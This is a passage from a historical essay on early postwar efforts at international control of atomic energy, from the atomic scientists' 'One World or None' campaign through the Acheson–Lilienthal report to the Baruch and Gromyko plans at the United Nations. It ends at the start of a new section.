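The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945), published twelve days after Hiroshima, ended by offering readers "a choice between one world or none". The Federation used *One World or None* as the title of a one-dollar paperback, which Katharine Way of the Chicago laboratory and the editor Dexter Masters brought out in March 1946. It sold about 100,000 copies.

One of the National Committee's leaflets summarised the campaign's argument in three points: there could be no secret and no defence, and there must be world control. Truman, Attlee and King had argued much the same in the Agreed Declaration. Most of the essays in *One World or None* support the first two points. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that any industrial country, including the Soviet Union, could build a bomb in about six years, which proved to be an overestimate. The physicist Louis Ridenour granted that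 engineers might learn to shoot down some missiles, but argued that any imperfect defence against atomic bombs would still allow unacceptable losses.

Edward Condon, who headed the National Bureau of Standards, pointed out that a bomb need not arrive by air. An enemy could leave it in a crate, a piano or a filing cabinet, and nobody would know who had put it there. Condon recalled that when Congress asked Oppenheimer whether any instrument could detect a bomb in a closed crate, Oppenheimer named a screwdriver, meaning that someone would have to open the crate. General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces wrote that destruction from the air had become so cheap compared with the damage it did that no effort at international cooperation would be too great if it prevented such attacks.

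Two contributors wrote about politics. The chemist Harold Urey warned that, without an agreement, secrecy would spread until citizens had to accept decisions "blindly and from a few men in power". Irving Langmuir visited Moscow in June 1945 and came back convinced that the Soviet Union was well on its way to building a bomb. He still thought agreement was possible if Americans stopped insisting that their ideas of freedom and democracy prevail everywhere.

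The contributors agreed much less about the third point. Szilard proposed an inspection system, the columnist Walter Lippmann wanted international law that would punish individuals, and Einstein wanted a supranational organisation with its own armed forces. The Federation's closing chapter offered no plan, but asked readers to discuss the book, keep themselves informed and write to Congress. According to Drueding, the campaigners believed that anyone who understood the facts would reach their political conclusions, as most of them had. But a voter who knew that no defence existed still had to decide whether to trust inspectors, and physicists had no special authority on that question. In a review, Elmer Davis, who had run the wartime Office of War Information, complained of the contributors' "terrifying unawareness of politics", though he offered no solution of his own.

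Sixty years later, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None*, Ivan Oelrich found the essays' technical forecasts remarkably good and their political ones mixed. The essays described a shifting group of wary atomic powers, rather like Europe before 1914, and none predicted a world divided between two blocs. That seems right, although Langmuir at least foresaw where the trouble would come from.

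### Control of the atom, or government of the world

Szilard thought control of atomic energy had to come before world government. He doubted that foreign inspectors could find everything, so he wanted scientists to inspect their own countries. After a treaty, the President would ask American scientists and engineers to report any secret violation to the international authority, and Congress would amend the Espionage Act to make this legal. Scientists would also spend part of each year abroad, where they could report what they knew and ask for asylum. To make the inspectors' work easier, all countries would give up atomic power stations for ten to fifteen years. The Franck Report had described the same bargain when it discussed rationing ore. The scheme was weak because it required extraordinary courage from Soviet engineers and depended on Stalin letting them travel.

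Lippmann's position was between Szilard's and Einstein's. He thought that if the law applied to individuals, as it did at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders, an international authority could stop people from making bombs without abolishing the Security Council veto.

Einstein thought control of one weapon would not be enough. Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* quotes his view that atomic energy "has not created a new problem" but made an old one more urgent. As long as sovereign nations had great power, he argued, there would be wars, and sooner or later one of them would be atomic. He wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. TIME reported that he would have let the Soviets write the first draft of the constitution because they did not have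 the bomb. He opposed moving in small steps because the Americans would keep the secret of the bomb in the meantime without convincing anyone else of their reasons.

In a 1947 article, excerpted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Einstein admitted that a world government that let no member secede might face civil war. He was willing to form such a government without the Soviet Union if necessary.

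Some of the younger scientists agreed with him. In November 1945 four men at Oak Ridge began writing to 154 leaders in politics, science and culture, mostly American and British, to ask whether nations should set up a world government immediately or let the United Nations grow into one. Inkstick reports that more than a hundred replied. The four thought all nations would have to hand over "all of their external sovereignty", including the power to declare war.

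World government had supporters before the public knew about the atomic bomb. According to Common Dreams, which favours the idea, Wendell Willkie's *One World* sold 1.5 million copies in four months in 1943, and students were founding federalist chapters from 1942. The bomb gave these supporters, and the internationalists who had once placed their hopes in aviation, a much stronger argument for what they already wanted.

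Advocates of world government fairly objected that inspectors with no authority above the great powers could report a violation but not stop it. The other camp could answer, just as fairly, that a government that refused to admit inspectors would hardly surrender its army. By July 1947 the Emergency Committee had nevertheless sided with Einstein in favor of world government. TIME's *Atomic Age* (1947) reports that the committee's members asked whether a supranational government was realistic and answered that "nothing less is realistic". The magazine remarked that they took the question no further than Einstein's estimate that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of mankind. That estimate, if true, was a reason to want a world government, but not evidence that nations would form one.

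### Frightening the public

The campaigners openly tried to frighten people. Urey began an article in *Collier's* magazine in January 1946 with the words "I write this to frighten you". Philip Morrison, a physicist who had walked through the ruins of Hiroshima, gave that city only a few pages in the book *One World or None* and then described the same bomb falling on New York, because Americans would find it easier to imagine. TIME's *Science* column called the book a "calm, hair-raising warning". A short film with the same title showed rings of crosses spreading over a map of Chicago.

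The scientists based their campaign on the theory that fear would unite nations, which they applied to voters instead of statesmen. Einstein told the *Atlantic Monthly* in late 1945 that the bomb might intimidate the human race into putting its international affairs in order, which he said it would not do without the pressure of fear.

The campaign ran into trouble in the summer of 1946. On 1 July the United States exploded a bomb over a fleet of 73 old ships at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, and only two sank at once. The reported damage grew over the following days, but the first impression lasted, and newspapers suggested that the scientists had exaggerated.

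The polls are harder to interpret. In August 1945 Gallup found that 85 percent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, and that about seven in ten wanted their country to keep the secret rather than entrust it to the Security Council. A year later 54 percent told Gallup they favored turning the United Nations into a world government with control over every country's armed forces, including America's, and only 24 percent objected. The campaign may have changed minds, but it is at least as likely that many people supported world government as a general idea and still did not want to hand over the bomb, which was the only part of it on offer. Leonard Cottrell and Sylvia Eberhart surveyed Americans before and after the Bikini tests for *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age* (1948) and found that people were well aware of the danger but did not worry about it much.

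Einstein wrote in *Atomic War or Peace* (1947) that the public had heard the warning and had "to a large extent" dismissed it from its consciousness. He suggested that people do well to forget a danger they cannot avert. The campaign had told the public that there was no defence and that the remedy was a change in the whole international order, which left frightened readers with little to do except write to a senator. In the same article, Einstein doubted fear as a tool of diplomacy and thought that if the United States built up its stock of bombs to frighten the Soviet Union into accepting international control, it would only deepen the antagonism.

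### The "atomic secret"

Few beliefs annoyed the scientists more than the idea that the bomb depended on a secret the United States could keep. Truman had encouraged this belief by promising to guard the secret until there was some means of control. In a January 1947 letter to possible donors, Einstein wrote on behalf of the Emergency Committee, "There is no secret and there is no defense" (Einstein, 1947).

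Anyone who thought that a formula in a safe protected the country would see international control as giving the formula away, which made the scientists' main proposal look like a kind of treason. The scientists' fame may have made matters worse. The press treated them as wizards, which presumably suggested that they had secrets. One article quoted in the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* called them "awesome creatures". Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had been after atomic information, which must have convinced many readers that there was something worth stealing.

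The slogan claimed too much. The Franck Report had acknowledged that secrecy might give the United States a few years of monopoly, which was what some officials wanted.

### The fight over the domestic law

The May–Johnson bill of October 1945, named after its two sponsors, would have given a part-time commission control over all atomic research, with a full-time administrator who could be a serving military officer. Breaking its security rules could have brought up to ten years in prison, or up to thirty if the offender meant to harm the country. Drueding does not think the bill was a deliberate attempt to seize military control. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence publicly endorsed it, which dismayed their junior colleagues. The House committee held one day of hearings and tried to end them there.

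The scientists forced a second day of hearings on the May-Johnson bill, and by December 1945 they had in effect killed it. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement that month, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The new law put five civilian commissioners in control of atomic energy and made the government the owner of all fissile material. The campaigners considered it their great victory.

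The scientists had spent a year saying there was no secret to protect, but they helped to pass a law that imposed secrecy. As fear of spies grew, Congress tightened the bill, and the final Atomic Energy Act barred the government from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards were working. Passing secrets to harm the United States could carry the death penalty.

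The fight also took up most of the months when American officials were deciding what to offer the Soviet Union. Drueding calls international control the goal the scientists most wanted and least understood how to pursue. In Congress they could testify, find allies, and see a bill pass or fail, but they had no such way of reaching Moscow. The law was more than a distraction, though, because without May–Johnson there might have been no national Federation, and the scientists also had an international reason for opposing the bill. Howard Curtis of Oak Ridge said that a foreign physicist who read it would conclude that the Americans "are getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

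### Investigations

In the summer of 1946 an investigator for the House Committee on Un-American Activities, which hunted for communists, reported on the scientists at Oak Ridge. The report criticized them for, among other things, supporting international civilian control and writing to people abroad. Congressman J. Parnell Thomas read the report into the record to try to stop McMahon's bill. He failed, but he scared the Federation's leaders. Two of its officers, probably Higinbotham and a colleague, told the Attorney General that they feared communists were taking posts in the movement. Two days later the National Committee on Atomic Information dismissed its director, Daniel Melcher, and 13 of its 14 staff resigned.

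According to a Pace University history, Truman's 1947 loyalty order made scientists on the federal payroll afraid of being labelled communists. In March 1948 Thomas's committee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", based only on his associations. Members of the Federation began warning one another not to speak outside their field. These pressures help explain why the movement faded, but most came too late to explain the failure of the talks, which had deadlocked by the end of 1946. By March 1947 the groups had largely given up on international control. In June 1948 the Emergency Committee stopped raising money because its members could no longer agree on what to ask for.

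### Peace through deterrence

Some people accepted the scientists' account of the danger but not their remedy. Political scientists at Yale wrote *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), and General Eisenhower owned a copy of their February draft. In the book's introduction, Frederick Dunn praised the scientists for conveying the urgency, but thought they tended to expect "mechanical answers" to a political problem.

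Dunn saw two difficulties. The first was that states would have to accept control voluntarily, since no higher power could impose it, yet the bomb made cheating more rewarding than any earlier weapon had. If every country but one kept its promise, the one that secretly built bombs could dictate to the rest, and its advantage would grow the more faithfully the others disarmed. The second was that a country facing atomic attack could not wait for an international body to deliberate. Dunn thought inspection was the only promising safeguard, but said it would have to be practically infallible if states were to rely on it alone. The nearest precedent, the inspection system for narcotics, had hardly worked where a government condoned the traffic.

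Bernard Brodie, the book's editor, thought the bomb itself could prevent war. An aggressor who expected atomic bombs on his own cities in return would have nothing to gain by attacking, he argued, and armed forces should now exist mainly to prevent wars. A country could deter a rival without having more bombs, as long as it had enough and placed them so that it could still retaliate after a devastating attack. Later strategists would call this ability a secure second strike.

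The campaigners had several replies. The Emergency Committee's six basic facts, printed in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946), included the claim that preparedness against atomic war was futile and would ruin the social order. The *Bulletin*'s editors argued that the Soviet Union could better survive a long contest, since its cities were less exposed and its people were used to regimentation. Condon's crate was perhaps the best reply, because nobody can retaliate against an attacker he cannot identify, though no government has yet attacked this way. Oelrich concedes that the scientists thought deterrence much less certain and powerful than it seems to have been in the Cold War. Brodie's forecast has been more accurate than theirs, although decades without an atomic war do not show how much of that was luck.

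### Threats and preventive war

The scientists kept saying that the Soviet Union was bound to get the bomb within a few years, which could also lead someone to conclude that the United States should use force before then. General Groves wrote in a January 1946 memorandum that if the United States were truly realistic, it would let no country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the means of any that tried. In 1950 General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him.

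The most surprising person on this side is Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and former pacifist. According to *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47*, a volume of his papers, he argued for forcing world government on the world in an article he wrote in August 1945, before Japan surrendered. That October he proposed a confederation under American leadership and wrote that, if the Soviet Union refused to join after due time, a pretext for war would not be difficult to find.

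People still argue about what Russell was advocating. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported preventive war a communist invention. In 1959 he told the BBC interviewer John Freeman that he had wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted control of atomic weapons, and that he did not repent of it. His defenders say that he expected the threat to succeed and so never called for a war. But he conceded to Freeman that you cannot threaten unless you are prepared to have your bluff called. He seems to have advocated a threat that he thought would probably work, and to have accepted war if it did not. He wanted much the same world authority as Einstein did, but he no longer expected fear of the bomb alone to make the Soviet Union join it.

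Urey came close to the same reasoning. In July 1947 he predicted that war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union could make atomic bombs, though he called for a supranational government. The *Bulletin*'s editors noted that Szilard refused to regard preventive war as morally justifiable. He worried that ordinary Americans were being drawn toward it because they had never before had to fear that a long, uneasy peace would end with war in their own cities. In *To Stalin*, which the *Bulletin* published in late 1947, he urged Stalin to break the deadlock by speaking to the American people on the radio, perhaps once a month, and by inviting the President to address the Russians in return. Because the Logan Act of 1799 restricts private dealings with foreign governments, Szilard had asked the Attorney General for permission to send it as a real letter, but he never received permission.

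Bohr had told Roosevelt that the bomb should make a new approach to international relations easier. Szilard now wrote that most of those who had time to think about it had seen "from the start" that the bomb, and the way the United States had used it, would make a settlement harder. The *Bulletin*'s editors titled their comment "Working for a Miracle" and cited Fermi's definition of a miracle as anything with a ten percent chance of happening.

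## The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of March 1946

In the first months of 1946, five men working privately for the State Department agreed on how international control should work, which the campaigners never did. Their plan became the basis of the American proposal to the United Nations.

On 7 January 1946 James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his Under Secretary of State, to study the safeguards the American government would need. The other members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a former War Department official. At their first meeting they decided that they could not judge safeguards without a plan to apply them to, and they asked a board of consultants to write one. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves almost prevented the board from being formed by recommending his own technical advisers instead.

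David Lilienthal, the chairman, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation that owned dams and sold their electricity. Three others were company executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric. The fifth member, Robert Oppenheimer, wrote most of the report and taught the others the physics, though Thomas, who had been the Manhattan Project's chief adviser on chemistry, presumably needed less teaching.

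### Five sceptics

At first the consultants thought they could only list the options, with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and recommend none. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists, engineers and geologists, and met almost continuously from 25 February. After about a month they agreed that a plan was possible and what its main points should be. They showed Acheson's committee a draft in early March, revised it twice, and signed the final version on 16 March, a little over seven weeks after they started.

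In *Atomic Energy Control*, a lecture to students at Dartmouth College, Barnard (1948) recalled that it had seemed "almost fantastic" to hope that the five could agree on anything, or that they could then persuade anyone else, including the US Senate. At first he thought the bomb so dangerous that the world should stop producing fissile material altogether and give up research in the field. Lilienthal and Thomas changed his mind by arguing that few people would go on supporting an international body that only prohibited things. If it also had constructive work to do, some people would have a stake in keeping it alive.

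The consultants believed that others who studied the facts as closely would be persuaded, as they had been. The atomic scientists believed the same of the public. But the five consultants were all Americans, had the same physics teacher, and had seen secrets they could not publish. Their agreement is fairly good evidence that the plan made technical sense, but very weak evidence of how the Soviet government would see it.

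### The case against relying on inspection

The consultants unanimously concluded that an agreement not to build bombs, checked by inspectors, would fail as long as countries ran their own atomic plants. They had begun with this scheme, which was the obvious one in 1946. The Franck Report had described a version in which inspectors would account for every pound of uranium.

Because peaceful and military work overlap, an inspector who finds a reactor still does not know what its owner intends and has to keep watching where the plutonium goes. Inspectors would also have to cover every stage from the mine to the weapon, since a country could divert material at any of them. The consultants did not think outside checks at any single point could be reliable enough.

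The inspectors would also have to know as much as the people running the plants. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that nobody can search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. A country that found an easier way to enrich uranium would have good reason to hide it, and an agency that did no research would not know what to look for.

The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check instruments and accounts, question people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants doubted that able people would want the job, which offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Barnard later said that the inspectors in America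 would have to be Chinese, Russian, French or Swedish, because other countries would suspect American ones of bias. He said they would also need to understand slang well enough to notice what people were saying on the side, and he doubted that the world had enough such people.

The consultants argued that fear would be reason enough for a country to cheat on an agreement it had freely signed. Each government would know that its rivals had plants that could make bomb material, and would wonder whether they were secretly using them to do so. That suspicion would be a strong incentive to start secret work first. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) treats this concern with national rivalry as the main basis of the consultants' proposals.

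The consultants were therefore less hopeful than Bohr had been about the effects of fear. They thought fear would also push governments to break an agreement, unless someone first took the dangerous plants out of national control.

The argument about intentions is the strongest of these, because it holds no matter how many inspectors there are or how good they are. The consultants' complaint that foreign inspectors would cause friction is weaker, because their own plan also put foreigners inside each country, to run mines and factories and to search for ore. They hoped people would resent these foreigners less if they brought electricity and engineering advice. That might have been true of people living near a plant, but a government that wanted to keep foreigners out for military reasons would hardly have cared what they brought.

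### Why uranium set a boundary

The consultants became more hopeful when they saw that every route to a bomb went through uranium. Nuclei release energy on a large scale only when very light ones join, which is called fusion, or very heavy ones split. Fusion powers the sun, but the consultants did not expect anyone to sustain it on earth in the foreseeable future. Uranium is the only heavy element found in nature that can keep a chain reaction going. The consultants did not name uranium-233, an explosive that a uranium reactor can make from thorium, and Wu notes that the way to make it was still classified.

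Complete control of uranium would therefore be enough to prevent bombs, and the consultants wanted to control thorium as well only in case some uranium escaped control. American scientists set off the first hydrogen bomb, which used fusion, within seven years. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it, so making one still required uranium.

Because uranium was indispensable, the consultants could base control on a material instead of on secrecy. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who traces this approach to Oppenheimer. Even a country that knew exactly how to build a bomb could not build one without ore. Barnard thought this made the bomb the easiest means of mass destruction to control. A small country could make biological weapons in small laboratories, he said, but making bomb material took vast plants and huge amounts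 of power, and producing plutonium gave off heat that was hard to hide. He also hoped that controlling the bomb together would make it easier for countries to control other weapons of mass destruction.

The consultants' geology proved less accurate than their physics. Rich ores had seemed scarce, and Groves claimed in December 1945 that the trust through which the United States and its allies bought ore controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output. By the 1950s, according to Summerscales, uranium had proved so much more abundant that controlling the mines was no longer workable. The consultants had claimed only that their boundaries would hold for a decade or two, and they wanted surveyors to have the right to return to any region because they expected new deposits to be found. They also hoped that the area to be watched would shrink as the surveyors ruled places out, but it would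 probably have grown.

### "Safe" and "dangerous" activities

The consultants proposed that an international body take over all the dangerous work and leave the rest to nations and private companies. They called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve after small changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality, and making a weapon from it. A plant could therefore count as dangerous even if its owner needed several others to produce a bomb.

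| Activity | Who would run it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | International body | Supplies the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | International body | Makes fissile material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | International body | Makes fissile material |
| Research on atomic explosives | International body | Leads directly to weapons |
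| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Nations and companies | Cannot contribute to a bomb |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Nations and companies, under licence | Too little material, in a form unsuitable for bombs |
| Power reactors with denatured fuel | Nations and companies, under licence and some supervision | Diverting the fuel would be slow and conspicuous |

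"Denatured" fuel contained an added material that was supposed to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a country that diverted such fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

The division meant that inspectors would not have to guess at motives. When nations may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to find out where the ore is going. But if only the international body may mine it, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owners say it is for. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light" in itself. The same applied to an unauthorized plutonium reactor or enrichment plant.

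A country that wanted to cheat would have no legal stocks of its own to divert, so it would have to hide the whole chain from mine to bomb. The consultants wrote that an effort of this size "should be impossible to hide", though elsewhere they granted that a country might conceal even a vast one. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 surprised most American intelligence officials, which supports the more cautious statement. But the comparison is unfair, because the Americans lacked the surveyors and engineers that the plan would have given them inside the Soviet Union.

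The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because the safe power reactors needed fuel that only the international body could make. The consultants calculated that the body's own plants would generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from the safe reactors, so it would own about half of any large atomic power industry.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants called this body the Atomic Development Authority. It would be a United Nations agency with its own charter and staff recruited from many countries. It would search the world for uranium and thorium, own or lease every useful deposit, and run the mines and refineries. It would also build and operate the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Its research would include atomic explosives, so that no government could secretly get ahead of it. Barnard was always doubtful about weapons research by the United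 Nations, but saw no other way for the Authority to recognise secret work.

The Authority would keep ownership of all the fuel and lease it to countries with licensed reactors. A country that wanted a reactor would submit the design, and the Authority's engineers would check it for any place where someone could insert uranium or thorium to make new fissile material. The engineers would then visit often, mainly to give technical advice. The consultants thought the engineers would learn more this way than inspectors would.

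The plan was much vaguer about places where the Authority had neither a lease nor a survey to carry out. If its staff suspected a secret plant there, they might take their evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to let them in. The consultants admitted that this raised many questions but, like Bohr and the Franck Report, did not say what would happen if the government refused. They also suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority, but did not discuss the veto, which Bernard Baruch would soon make a central issue.

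Barnard contributed the part of the plan on where to put the dangerous plants. He told his audience that if they were all in the Azores, the Portuguese islands in the Atlantic, the Americans and Russians would object that Britain could easily seize them. Any other single site would raise the same problem, so he wanted to spread the plants among the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps France. The consultants called this a "strategic balance" and gave it priority over where people needed electricity, though each host country could choose the site within its own borders and take over the power as it left the plant.

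### What happens if a country seizes a plant

Suppose the Authority is fully established and runs similar plutonium plants in the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and France. One night Soviet troops seize the plant on Soviet soil. The consultants expected any United Nations guards there to be no more than a token force.

The Authority's foreign staff would see the soldiers arrive, and its headquarters would know something was wrong as soon as the plant stopped reporting. The other governments would probably hear within a day, and they would not need to argue about what it meant, because no country could lawfully take the plant. If the Soviet Union had instead owned the plant and quietly removed some plutonium, inspectors might have found only a discrepancy in the accounts, which both sides could dispute for months.

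The Soviet government would still not have an arsenal. Barnard and colleagues estimated that it would take "a year or more" after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war significantly. The estimate assumed that the Authority had kept its stocks of bomb-grade material small and had denatured or diluted the rest where it could. Meanwhile, the American, British and French governments could take over the plants on their own territory and start making bombs too. They could also go to war at once. Barnard said in 1947 that a country caught breaking such an agreement had in effect already started a war, and that nobody would wait nine months for the Security Council to investigate.

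The estimate of a year is the weakest part of this example. A government planning a seizure could design its bombs beforehand and secretly prepare the workshops to assemble them. Designing a bomb takes far less space and power than making plutonium, so it would be the easiest part of the work to hide. Countries would also start from different positions, even with identical plants. The Americans had already built bombs, so they would be faster than anyone else, at least in the early years, while a country with no plant on its soil would have to depend on its allies.

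If the plan worked as the consultants hoped, the seizure would lead to an arms race from a roughly equal start, or to a war that did not begin with a surprise atomic attack. Barnard acknowledged that the plan would not keep atomic bombs out of a long war, but he thought the warning it provided was worth having because a surprise attack might destroy many cities in one night. He told the students that with so much at stake they were "justified in taking long shots".

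### Denaturing

Denaturing made it possible to leave so much of the field to nations and companies. It meant mixing the explosive with another isotope, a form of the same element with a slightly different mass, which chemists could not remove by ordinary means. Uranium-235, for example, becomes useless for a bomb when mixed with enough uranium-238, but it can still fuel a reactor.

The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and within two weeks it had to correct public misunderstanding of denaturing. Groves convened twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, whose statement appears in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They said that denaturing would not prevent every kind of atomic weapon, though it would make some much less effective. A country would probably need one to three years to build a plant that could remove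 the added isotope and then process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But they thought it unwise to count on even one year's delay if the country might already have such a plant.

The consultants had wanted denaturing to reduce the need for inspection. After this correction, denaturing itself depended on inspection to rule out hidden separation plants.

Zaidi and Dafoe go further and write that denaturing was not technically possible. That seems too sweeping for uranium, since most power reactors today run on uranium that is far too dilute for a bomb. It is fair for plutonium, because no practical additive makes plutonium useless in weapons. Without denatured plutonium, many of the reactors the consultants had called safe would have been dangerous by the consultants' own definition. The Authority would have had to own those reactors as well, supervise them much more closely,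 or forbid them.

The consultants had partly allowed for this. They warned that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs, and they wanted the Authority to keep revising which activities it classed as safe. But a government that had built power stations because they were classed as safe would not have given them up easily. The consultants asked how the Authority could regain control of such activities, but offered no answer. By late 1947 Barnard was telling students that some people familiar with the subject had come back to his original view that it was better to build no plants at all. They argued that atomic power was at least a generation away, so the plants would create something to seize without doing much good. Barnard replied that the Authority would then be only a police force, and few people would support it.

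### American secrets and American bombs

The consultants described how the Authority would work once it was complete. But the United States began with all the bombs and most of the plants, and would have to give up its monopoly in stages. Acheson's committee expected the United States to release information at four points: during the negotiations, when governments set up the Authority, when the Authority began industrial production, and when it took over research on explosives.

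The committee tried to estimate how much time the earliest disclosures would save a rival. If a country had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build atomic weapons in five years, the disclosures might shorten that time "by as much as a year", but they would make no appreciable difference to a country working more slowly. The consultants thought no reliable estimate was possible, because nobody in Washington knew how much a rival already understood or what it was planning, but they guessed that a rival might gain anything from nothing to about a year.

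They had a good argument for accepting the risk. In December 1945 a committee of seven Manhattan Project scientists had sorted the American secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually, and those to keep unless there was effective international control. The consultants compared these lists with what the negotiators at the United Nations would need to know, and found that all of it was either already public or in one of the first two groups. The United States would therefore reveal early only what its own experts wanted it to release sooner or later, with or without a treaty. Soviet spies had already obtained information from Los Alamos, so the disclosures may have been worth less to Moscow than the committee supposed.

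American bombs were a harder problem. Acheson and his colleagues wrote in their covering letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but they did not say which, and the plan did not require it to stop when it made the proposal or even when the Authority opened. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the country would still be in a favourable position, because it would have plants on its own soil throughout. They meant this to make the plan acceptable in Washington, but a Soviet reader could take it as a warning that the strategic balance would not exist in the early years, when he might need it most.

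The consultants also insisted that the Authority begin by taking control of raw materials, since nothing else could work until it had. Its surveyors would have been looking for uranium in the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs and might be making more.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report left the rest of the timetable to negotiation. It said that the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. This was true of the finished system, but a country had to get through the transition first, and a government that thought it might not survive the transition had no reason to sign. Byrnes had published the report only as a basis for discussion. Baruch, a financier whom Truman appointed that March to represent the United States on the UNAEC, would present the official proposal.

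## The Baruch and Gromyko plans at the United Nations

Baruch was 75 when Truman appointed him. He had made a fortune on Wall Street and advised presidents of both parties, and few men in America were more trusted by the public. The Senate was still arguing over the domestic atomic energy law that spring. Many in Congress wanted to keep all atomic information in the country, and Truman apparently chose Baruch because Congress would trust him to guard it. Wu reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. In return, Baruch promised in writing that the United States would not sign a treaty or reveal anything until safeguards existed, and that Congress would have to approve any agreement.

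This standing also gave Baruch power over the policy. He resented the publication of the Acheson–Lilienthal report because people might take it for the official position and treat him as a "messenger boy". He was satisfied only when Truman and Byrnes agreed to consider his views. He chose his own team, including the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's consultants declined to continue working as groups under Baruch, partly because they wanted to stay free to criticise him. Hancock did not regret this, because he thought scientists were rightly unbending in their own field but carried the habit into politics.

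### What Baruch changed

Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946, at the UNAEC's first meeting. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he began, with "quick" meaning the living. Most of the plan he then described, including the Atomic Development Authority, came from the consultants.

Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. He listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and asked for penalties "as immediate and certain in their execution as possible" that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He had first wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, but Byrnes refused and a senator told him to "stick to his knitting". Wu suspects that Baruch, limited to atomic energy, tried to make that one agreement as strict as he could.

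Many atomic scientists had hoped that terror of the bomb would change how governments behaved. Baruch trusted penalties instead. He told the commission that "terror is not enough to inhibit the use of the atomic bomb", because terror had never stopped men from using a weapon.

Baruch also gave private industry a larger role. Mining companies had lobbied him against international ownership, and Hancock argued that a country whose mines produced uranium as a by-product would never hand them over. Baruch offered the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer word than ownership. Companies and governments could keep running mines under its control, though it would own all the uranium and thorium they produced. This weakened one of the consultants' best ideas, that any mine the Authority did not run would be a violation in itself. Inspectors would again have to check whether each mine was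 declaring all its ore. When Hancock said he preferred more inspection to more ownership, Acheson replied that the Russians would not accept it.

Baruch kept the consultants' survey of the world's uranium and thorium as one of the first steps in his plan. He said nobody could plan fairly for mining and distribution until everyone knew where the ore was, and he wanted the Authority's staff to enter and leave every country freely. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign geologists before the United States gave up any bombs.

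### Gromyko's answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws to punish anyone who broke the ban. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to work out how to ensure compliance.

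| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What countries give up first | Secrecy about their uranium and thorium | Atomic bombs, which only the United States had |
| Who runs the dangerous plants | The Atomic Development Authority | National governments |
| Who inspects | The Authority's international staff, with free access | Left to a committee; Soviet delegates later accepted periodic visits to declared plants |
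| Who punishes | The Security Council | Each country under its own laws, and the Security Council if necessary |
| Who can block punishment | No single country | Any of the five permanent members |

The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought that Gromyko had offered "no plan at all", only a few principles and a proposal for more committees. That judgement is fair on verification. In late July Gromyko told the commission's control committee that he did not favour only national punishment, since the Security Council could impose sanctions too. But according to *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report of 31 July 1946, he added that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that the only guarantee of control was cooperation among nations. This was a weak guarantee, because countries that could rely on one another's cooperation would hardly have needed a treaty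 with penalties.

Gromyko, however, was much more definite than Baruch about when the bombs would be destroyed, and gave a deadline of three months. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate system was in "effective operation", with punishments in place, but he gave no date. In one passage he seemed to ask for even more, saying that a country about to give up a "winning" weapon needed a guarantee of safety against biological weapons and gas as well, and perhaps against war itself. Read literally, that demand would have postponed American disarmament for ever.

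### If the agreement failed after its first stage

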